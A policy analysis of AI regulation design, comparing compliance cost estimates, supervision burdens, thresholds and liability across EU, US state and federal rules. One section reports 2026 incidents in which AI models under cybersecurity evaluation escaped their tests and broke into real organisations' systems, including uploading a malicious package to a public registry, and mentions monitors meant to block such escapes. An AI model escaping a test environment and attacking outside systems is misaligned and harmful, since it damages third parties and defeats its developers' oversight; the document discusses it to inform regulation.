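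Colorado's 2026 act should have a smaller effect on business than the GDPR. The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which online advertising depends on, while a landlord in Colorado can keep scoring applicants as long as it explains what it is doing. But the act could repeat the GDPR's effect on suppliers, because a small deployer worried about its duties may prefer a vendor with a large legal department.

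### Disputed estimates for Europe's high-risk systems

Published estimates of what the AI Act will initially cost a company with one high-risk system range from about €10,000 to €600,000. Much of the difference comes from whether the estimate includes a quality management system, which is a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Setting one up costs roughly €330,000, according to The Future Society, which took the figure from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

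The European Commission's headline estimate of compliance costs left out quality management. The 2021 assessment put the maximum at around €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000–7,500 to verify some systems, according to the Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff argued that including quality management would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had it.

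Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* that complying with the act would cost a small or medium-sized firm up to €400,000. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this was false, and that the think tank had confused the impact assessment with a separate support study.

Each side's assumption fits some firms. A maker of medical devices already has a quality management system, but a five-person start-up selling software that ranks job applicants probably does not. The Omnibus has since allowed smaller companies to use simpler systems, which should lower the start-up's costs.

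The two sides' totals are easier to reconcile. According to CEPS (2021), the research institute behind the support study, Mueller's €31 billion seems to come from applying a 17% compliance cost to all AI investment. But the study assumed that the cost would apply to only 10% of AI systems. Taking 10% of Mueller's total leaves €3.1 billion over five years, or €620 million a year. The Commission's maximum was €200–600 million a year, including verification. CEPS also objected that Mueller had counted work companies would have done anyway, so even €620 million is probably too high. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats both the 17% and the €400,000.

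Newer estimates also differ. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, cites Commission figures of up to €319,000 at the start and up to €150,000 a year afterwards for a small or medium-sized firm. It says other studies put the initial cost at €600,000 once certification and staff are included. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system, which it also attributes to the Commission, but without naming a document. That range is for systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, so it is a poor guide to the start-up's costs in the example.

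All of these figures are forecasts. The Commission acknowledged in November 2025 that it had no reliable calculations of the Act's costs, because most of the rules did not yet apply. Based on a survey with 44 responses, it also warned that costs would rise by about a third if companies had to comply before technical standards were ready.

### Estimates for American laws

*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the official estimate that California commissioned for a draft of its privacy agency's rules on automated decisions. The state's economists assumed that each business would need 240 to 360 hours of programming, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply, so they averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of them did. They estimated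 a total of $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million in each later year. The final rules cover only software that substantially replaces human judgement, so they should cost less.

Rinehart, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, puts the cost of the automated-decision rules at $18–28 billion over ten years. He says his estimate uses the state's numbers, but the state's yearly figures add up to only about $2.0–3.1 billion, even without discounting future costs. He also thinks officials tend to underestimate compliance costs. As evidence, he cites a 2018 federal review of paperwork estimates, but that review found large errors in both directions.

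The closest official estimate for a compute-triggered duty comes from the US Commerce Department. In 2024, under President Biden's executive order, it proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with very large models or computing clusters. It expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours per company if there were 15. Industry groups called the estimate far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that compliance would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

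The evidence on New York's RAISE Act is much weaker. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read the bill as it stood in June 2025 and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, even 2,810 hours would cost only about $283,000, or 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. This excludes auditors' fees and the computing needed for tests. The legislature has since rewritten the act to resemble California's SB 53, so the figure is at best a rough guide to either law.

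Colorado's official analyses cover costs to government, not to business, but one agency did estimate its own costs as a user of software. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024) records that the state's Judicial Department expected to need $673,957 and 7.6 extra staff in the first year of the 2024 act, mostly in its probation service. The department assumed that the act covered any work done within an electronic system and that people would appeal more decisions. The legislature's analysts read the definition more narrowly and budgeted nothing for these costs. When a law has no size cutoff, its total cost depends heavily on how broadly it defines the regulated activity.

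### A few large bills or many small ones

The table compares cost estimates for rules with different triggers. The total for the EU's most powerful models combines The Future Society's cost estimates with Kumar and Manning's forecast of 32 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

| Rule | Who pays | Estimated cost to each | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed US reporting rule, triggered by compute | Up to 15 companies | 333 hours a year | 5,000 hours, or about $0.5 million a year at a lawyer's rate |
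| EU duties for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 12 developers | €1.0–1.4 million per model | €31–45 million a year |
| EU literacy duty, before the Omnibus softened it | About 222,750 firms | Up to €1,000 | Up to €223 million |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Providers of 5–15% of AI systems | About €10,000, plus verification for some | €200–600 million a year |
| California's draft rules on automated decisions | 13,000–52,000 businesses | $21,874–32,810 in the first year | $835 million, then $125–250 million a year |

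The broad rules cost far more in total, although each firm pays much less than a frontier developer. Even if the cryptocurrency executive's highest guess is right for all 15 companies, the federal reporting rule would cost about $12 million a year, a small fraction of the first-year cost of California's draft rules. These totals do not show which design is better value, because the rules address different harms.

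The literacy figure is a rough estimate. In a survey, 36% of respondents reported extra costs of up to €10,000 a year, and others reported more. The European Commission assumed a lower average of up to €1,000 per firm because it thought the survey overrepresented large companies, which have more staff to train. It also counted only firms with ten or more employees, although the duty applied to smaller ones too.

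Small additions to a duty are expensive when it covers so many firms. At the €40 an hour the Commission uses for labour, one extra hour of paperwork at each of 222,750 firms costs €8.9 million. Five extra hours would cost about as much as the upper estimate for all the new models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators who want an unconditional duty therefore have a strong reason to keep each requirement simple.

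The cost of a triggered duty falls on a small group that may be mostly foreign. Of the 12 developers likely to have exceeded the EU's cutoff, seven are American and one is European, according to *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026). Nagrath also objects that the EU bases its maximum fines on a company's worldwide revenue, which can far exceed its AI revenue. Microsoft, for example, had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its AI business was on course for $13 billion a year. The 7% maximum that Nagrath cites applies to prohibited practices. The maximum for breaching the rules on general-purpose models is 3%, which for Microsoft would still be about $8.5 billion, or 65% of its AI revenue. A company that complies pays no fine, but the risk of one gives it a reason to spend more on compliance than the estimates assume.

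### What supervision costs the regulator

A regulator can examine a dozen developers closely. If officials spent 1,000 hours a year on each, the work would take about seven full-time staff. Spending ten hours a year on each of 222,750 deployers would take about 1,300 full-time staff.

The seven would be hard to hire, because few people understand the most advanced models and AI companies pay them well. The European Commission cites this shortage as a reason for supervising these models centrally through its AI Office, instead of having 27 governments build their own teams. When it set up the office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, though many of them work on research and promoting AI. National governments supervise most other AI systems, but many missed the August 2025 deadline to name the responsible authorities, and many report lacking money and staff.

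Colorado has budgeted almost nothing to supervise deployers. The legislature provided $46,190 for the 2026 act, less than half the first estimate of $100,403, according to Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026). All of it is for consulting the public and writing the rules, and the estimate for the following year is zero, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026). The analysts expect the department to handle complaints with its existing staff and to choose which to investigate from among all its consumer cases.

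A triggered law also makes it easier to charge the regulated companies for supervision. New York will divide the cost of its new office among large frontier developers. Colorado could charge deployers a fee, but it would first have to find them, since they do not have to register.

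## Which harms does each design miss, and can the two be combined?

A safety duty prevents harm only if it binds someone who could have stopped the harm in time. Duties on deployers begin when someone puts a system to use, which is too late to prevent harm during training or testing. Duties on frontier developers do not cover a biased hiring tool built on a small model. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed incidents that tested both designs, because undeployed models had broken into real organisations' computers.

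### Break-ins that began as tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests of three Claude models. Anthropic told each model to find a secret hidden in a simulated network. The test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security company that had built the tests, but Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. One model could not reach its simulated target, so it attacked a real company with the same name. Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. The third scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

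Other companies had similar accidents. OpenAI's models escaped from a test through a previously unknown software flaw and then attacked Hugging Face. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth Claude incident and notes that the same outside partner built all four tests.

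None of these incidents involved a deployer, so a law like Colorado's would not have applied. The frontier laws cover the developers but not necessarily these incidents. California would probably not have required Anthropic to report its three incidents, because nobody died or was injured and the models had not deceived their developer.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, so the organisations it attacked could have done more to protect themselves. But one check of a test machine's internet connection would have protected all 9,000 targets that the third model scanned. Anthropic accepts that both it and Irregular could have made that check or watched the tests as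 they ran.

The developer and the tester also had the information. Anthropic had records of every run. The two victims it had reached had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have sued or complained to a regulator. The earliest incidents dated from April, and once the company began looking in July, it found all three within two days.

Some precautions are open only to the developer. A testing company can disconnect a machine but cannot retrain the model. In a later assessment, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another precaution, a monitor that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access.

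The vendor is usually best placed to find bias in a hiring tool. Suppose a tool approves 50% of men and 40% of equally qualified women. An employer with 20 applicants of each sex would expect it to approve ten men and eight women, a gap that chance could easily produce. A vendor with data on 20,000 applicants of each sex would expect 10,000 and 8,000 approvals, a gap that chance could not explain. But the employer is better placed to notice that the tool has confused one applicant with someone else.

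| Harm | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Who has the information | Duties that miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model breaks into real systems during a test | The developer and whoever runs the test | The same two, from their records | Duties on deployers |
| A thief copies an unreleased model | The developer | The developer | Duties on deployers |
| A hiring tool built on a small model favours men | The vendor | The vendor for patterns, the employer for single cases | Duties on frontier developers |
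| An agency rejects asylum seekers on a small model's advice | The agency | The agency | Duties on frontier developers |
| A criminal removes the safeguards from a downloadable model | The developer, before release | Often nobody | Duties on deployers, and on developers if the model is below the cutoff |

The asylum example comes from van der Geest, who attributes the danger to the stakes and the lack of human oversight, neither of which depends on the model's size. The case in the last row is the hardest to cover. Ansari finds that retraining a model can remove its built-in safeguards. A criminal will also ignore a deployer's duties, so only a duty that applies before release can help.

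### Does Europe's research exemption cover an escaped model?

The EU's AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. It separately excludes models built and used only for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question how far the Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. The answer matters because a company can have a model available internally for a long time before releasing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 for six months.

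Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes how the test incidents turned this into a practical dispute. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent had escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product reaches the market.

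The European Commission told Soares that developers must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the main training run. A Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told MLex (2026) that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" once an agent leaves the laboratory.

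The wording favours Scannell when a test stays inside the laboratory. His reading is harder to reconcile with the rest of the Act, which can require a developer to notify the Commission before a large training run is over. Legislators are unlikely to have included that duty if they had meant to exempt everything before release. The exclusion also covers only tests before a model's release. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.7 by June, so any tests run after that release would fall outside the exclusion. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions either, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial, which an accidental escape does not resemble.

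The official's compromise also has a drawback, because a developer with a badly sealed test environment would break no enforceable rule until a model got out and affected Europe. The duty would work much like liability, since two laboratories could take the same risk and only the unlucky one would face a penalty. By contrast, the general duty in section 112(r), the American chemical safety law, requires a facility to be safe before anything leaks.

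The EU's AI Office has begun enforcement by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, including whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, another software registry. The Commission therefore already treats at least some escapes from tests as reportable.

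Liability may not fill the gap. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether a developer should be able to make this argument about an escaped model without showing what the developer did to prevent the escape. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a European AI liability law after the Commission withdrew its earlier proposal.

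### How a weak rule on one party can lower safety

Most products built on large models pass through at least two companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model what happens when a regulator sets a minimum standard for only one of them. A general-purpose developer moves first and brings the technology to a safety level *β*₀. A specialist, which could be a vendor or a deployer, then adapts it for a particular use and raises safety to *β*₁. The two share the revenue, which rises with the final level of safety. If the developer receives a share *δ*, the profits are

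developer: *δrβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

specialist: (1 − *δ*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²,

where *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how fast each company's costs grow. Because costs rise with the square of the work, it is cheapest to share the work. The table sets *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ to 1 and divides the revenue equally.

| Minimum standard | Developer's work | Specialist's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
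|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.30 for the developer, 0.60 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A standard of 0.40 for the specialist lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.40. The developer knows the specialist must reach 0.40 regardless, so it does nothing and still earns slightly more than before. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some standard below the unregulated level always has this effect, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue.

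A standard of 0.60 for the specialist raises safety but takes all of the specialist's profit. Setting standards for both companies achieves the same safety at lower cost and leaves both better off than with no rules. The companies could not reach this result through a promise alone, because once the developer had done its share, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it had promised. A regulation that binds both companies makes the promise credible.

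The proofs assume that customers pay for safety, that the regulator enforces its standards perfectly, and that the specialist can add to safety but never reduce it. They also leave out harm to anyone except the two companies. Laufer and colleagues relax one assumption by letting the companies also invest in performance. In a simulated example with three specialists, a standard for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three uses, while standards for both sides avoided this. Nobody has tested the prediction on real AI companies. A developer with thousands of customers may also keep its model safe to protect its reputation.

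The model applies only loosely to Colorado's 2026 act, which mostly requires notices and explanations, not a minimum level of safety. It fits the EU's rules for high-risk uses better. It also implies that pairing a compute trigger for developers with a baseline for deployers can backfire, because only the deployer has a duty when a product runs on an AI model below the cutoff. A legislature can avoid this by also giving some duties to the vendor of any product for a regulated use, whatever the size of the AI model.

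### The case for relying mainly on triggers

Regulators have few experts, and triggers let them concentrate on a few companies. The EU's AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to Fortune (2026). That would be about three people for each of the twelve developers with models on Epoch's 2025 list, but only one for every 5,900 of the 222,750 firms that the Commission counted under its literacy duty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* notes that frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise. They also have the records that revealed the test incidents. A deployer exempt from an AI law must still obey the rules on discrimination, consumer protection and negligence. Supporters of triggers can accept that thresholds are, as Bommasani and colleagues put it, "often imperfect but necessary".

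This argument's weak point is its reliance on older laws, which rejected applicants are unlikely to use if they don't know that software was involved. As training becomes more efficient, models below the cutoff also gain dangerous abilities. Identifying the right companies achieves little if their duties are weak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all above the EU's cutoff when their models broke into other companies' systems.

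### The case for relying mainly on a baseline

A baseline duty has no threshold that a company can stay below or that goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. It can also cover dangers and parties that legislators did not foresee. America's general chemical duty almost certainly applied to the fertiliser in West, Texas, although ammonium nitrate was not on the list. In AI, testing companies are a similar omission. Reuters reports that Irregular's misconfiguration also let OpenAI's agents reach the internet, and that another incident occurred during an evaluation in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Neither tester had trained the model or was using it to make decisions about people. A duty on anyone who runs a powerful agent would have covered both testers.

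But the general duty did not prevent the explosion in West, because nobody from the agency had inspected the bins. A baseline that covers hundreds of thousands of firms will mostly go unchecked. It also has to be cheap enough for a letting agency with twelve staff, so a fixed duty will require very little of a company with billions in revenue. A duty of reasonable care avoids this problem because it requires more when the possible harm is greater. But it gives developers less certainty, since they may not learn what was reasonable until a court decides. For the largest harms, the penalty may also come too late to matter, because the company could not pay for the damage.

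### A light baseline with tiers above it

Section 112(r) combines a duty on everyone with a heavier programme for larger stocks, and the AI Act does something similar for general-purpose models. But the Act's lower tier would do little to prevent harm from a small dangerous model, since its duties, as Nemko lists them, mainly concern documents.

A baseline aimed at the 2026 incidents could require anyone who runs an AI agent to take reasonable steps to keep it out of other people's systems, and to tell the victims if it gets in. This would apply to a developer, a testing company and a small business whose agent handles its email. The small business might comply by leaving its supplier's default restrictions on. Large developers would have extra duties, such as having an outsider check their test environments.

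A baseline also reduces the jump in cost at the cutoff, but that alone would rarely justify it. In the earlier example of a rule that costs €50,000 above 50 workers, suppose a legislature applied €10,000 of the duties to every firm. The jump would fall to €40,000, and the loss from firms staying small would fall from €16.7 million a year to about €11.9 million. But if there were 100 firms at each size up to 50 workers, these 5,000 firms would pay €50 million a year. The baseline would have to prevent at least €45 million of harm a year to be worthwhile.

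### Several small steps instead of one large one

Splitting a duty among several cutoffs gives companies less reason to stop at any one of them. The 2019 bank tiers are consistent with this, but they are not a clean test because regulators also cut the total burden. For AI, suppose the EU's duties for the upper tier cost $1 million per model. Under the earlier assumptions, developers planning runs between 10²⁵ and about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would prefer to stop at 10²⁵. If duties costing $300,000 began at 10²⁵ and the other $700,000 began at 10²⁶, only those planning up to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ would stop at 10²⁵. A few planning between 10²⁶ and about 1.24 × 10²⁶ would stop at 10²⁶.

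The drawback is that models between the two thresholds would be exempt from the more expensive duties, so the legislature would have to decide which duties can wait until the upper threshold. Notifying the regulator, protecting the model from theft and reporting incidents are fairly cheap and help even if the model turns out to be harmless, so they should apply from the lower threshold. A yearly audit could start at the upper one. Having two thresholds also makes the law more complicated, though a company that knows its training compute can still tell which duties it has.

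### Averages and phase-in periods

Averaging a measure over time, as Dodd-Frank does over four quarters for banks, stops a company from avoiding a rule by dipping below the cutoff on the day that counts. But a similar average helped postpone Silicon Valley Bank's first stress test until after it had failed. A legislature might be tempted to average revenue because it can fall, but training compute needs no averaging because it is a running total that cannot fall.

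Basing the duties on several years of revenue would be risky in such a fast-growing industry. Suppose a developer earns $100 million, $300 million and $900 million in three successive years. California's rule uses the previous year's revenue, so the developer would pass the $500 million cutoff and take on the heavier duties in the fourth year. Its three-year average would be only $433 million, so a rule based on that average would delay those duties by at least a year. A French-style rule, which requires five consecutive years above the cutoff, would delay them until at least the eighth year. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be 625 times larger in the eighth year than in the fourth.

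Illinois offers a better template for AI regulation by giving a company 90 days after it first qualifies to hire an auditor. A newly qualifying company needs time to find an auditor but not to report that its model has broken into a hospital's computer systems. A law can therefore phase in the duties that take time to prepare for and start the urgent ones at once. This reduces certainty only slightly because the dates are fixed in advance.

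### Counting related companies and related models

Adding up the size of companies under common control keeps a company from staying below a threshold by splitting up only on paper. American bank regulators do this, and so do the three state AI laws when they measure revenue. It would not have helped with Iowa's hog farms, where the pollution came from many farms whose owners may have been unrelated. A start-up can also take on new duties unexpectedly when a larger company buys it. The main uncertainty is how much influence counts as control, since large technology firms often own minority stakes in AI developers.

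Ansari describes research on ways to build a powerful model without crossing a compute cutoff, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses another 8 × 10²⁴ to expand it. If each stage counts as a separate model, both are below the EU's cutoff, even though their combined compute is well above it.

Counting the compute used to train a model's ancestors would close this gap, but the rule would need a limit. If a developer trains a small model on text written by a large one, counting all of the large model's training compute would put almost every such small model above the cutoff. A developer that builds on someone else's model may also be unable to find out how much compute that model took to train. It may be enough to count ancestors that the same corporate group trained, since the developer can measure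 their compute and using them is the easiest way to avoid the cutoff.

### Power to designate a model below the line

The European Commission can place a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP in the upper tier if its abilities or impact are comparable to those of models above that threshold. This covers small but dangerous models that a compute trigger misses. It also gives developers less reason to stop just below the threshold, since doing so no longer guarantees an exemption.

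American financial regulators have used a similar power. Dodd-Frank let a council of regulators designate financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision, and the council chose AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. GE Capital was released from designation after shedding more than half its assets, which reduced risk in the way a regulator would want. MetLife sued and won in 2016, when a judge ruled that the council should have considered what designation would cost the company. By the end of 2018, none of the four was still designated.

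Designation is therefore slow, and companies can fight it case by case. It is a poor substitute for a well-placed cutoff but a useful backup for occasional exceptions. It also gives officials discretion, which could worry a small developer that has done nothing wrong. Published criteria and a deadline for the decision would reduce that worry, as does a developer's right under EU law to request a reassessment after six months. Designation also depends on officials knowing that the model exists.

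### Relative and regularly updated cutoffs

A cutoff that follows the best current models keeps the number of covered developers manageable, but it soon stops covering models with abilities already known to be dangerous. A legislature could combine a moving cutoff, for duties meant to discover new dangers, with a cutoff for known dangers that stays fixed or falls as training becomes more efficient. Van der Geest would also set separate cutoffs for different kinds of model, so that regulators would not judge an image generator against a language model.

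A moving threshold reduces certainty because a developer cannot always know how its model compares with rivals' unreleased ones. The regulator can fix this by publishing a figure each year that applies to training runs begun the following year. The interval between updates matters much more in AI than in banking. The FDIC's two-year interval would be far too long, because the largest training run would become 25 times as large in that time if it grew fivefold each year.

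The choice of who updates the figure also involves a trade-off. In California, only the legislature can act on the state's yearly review, which protects companies from sudden changes but makes delay likely. The European Commission can change its cutoff without new legislation but had not done so by the end of July 2026. A law could instead have the figure change automatically by a stated formula unless officials publish a reason to keep it.

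### Registration below the line

Regulators cannot designate a developer they do not know about. In Rhode Island, officials enforcing the air rules often did not know that smaller polluters existed, and America's general chemical duty requires no filing. New York's and Illinois's registers will not solve this problem for AI because they list only large frontier developers.

Registering developers somewhat below the EU's cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP would be cheap. In Kumar and Manning's data, each tenfold range of training compute contains roughly the same number of models, so starting registration at 10²⁴ FLOP would probably add a few dozen models a year to those above the cutoff. If there were 40 and each took ten hours to register, the total cost at a lawyer's rate would be about $40,000 a year. The form could ask for the developer's name, the training compute, the model's purpose and any tests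 for dangerous abilities. Researchers could also use the compute figures to see whether models cluster just below the cutoff. The register would need to keep some details secret, because a list of planned training runs would be valuable to competitors and spies.

The same approach would be far more expensive for deployers, because there are so many of them. In workplace safety regulation, the smallest American employers must keep full injury records only if the Bureau of Labor Statistics selects them for its yearly survey. An AI regulator could likewise ask a random sample of small deployers what software they use and how often applicants challenge its decisions. It could also register the vendors, who are fewer and know who their customers are.
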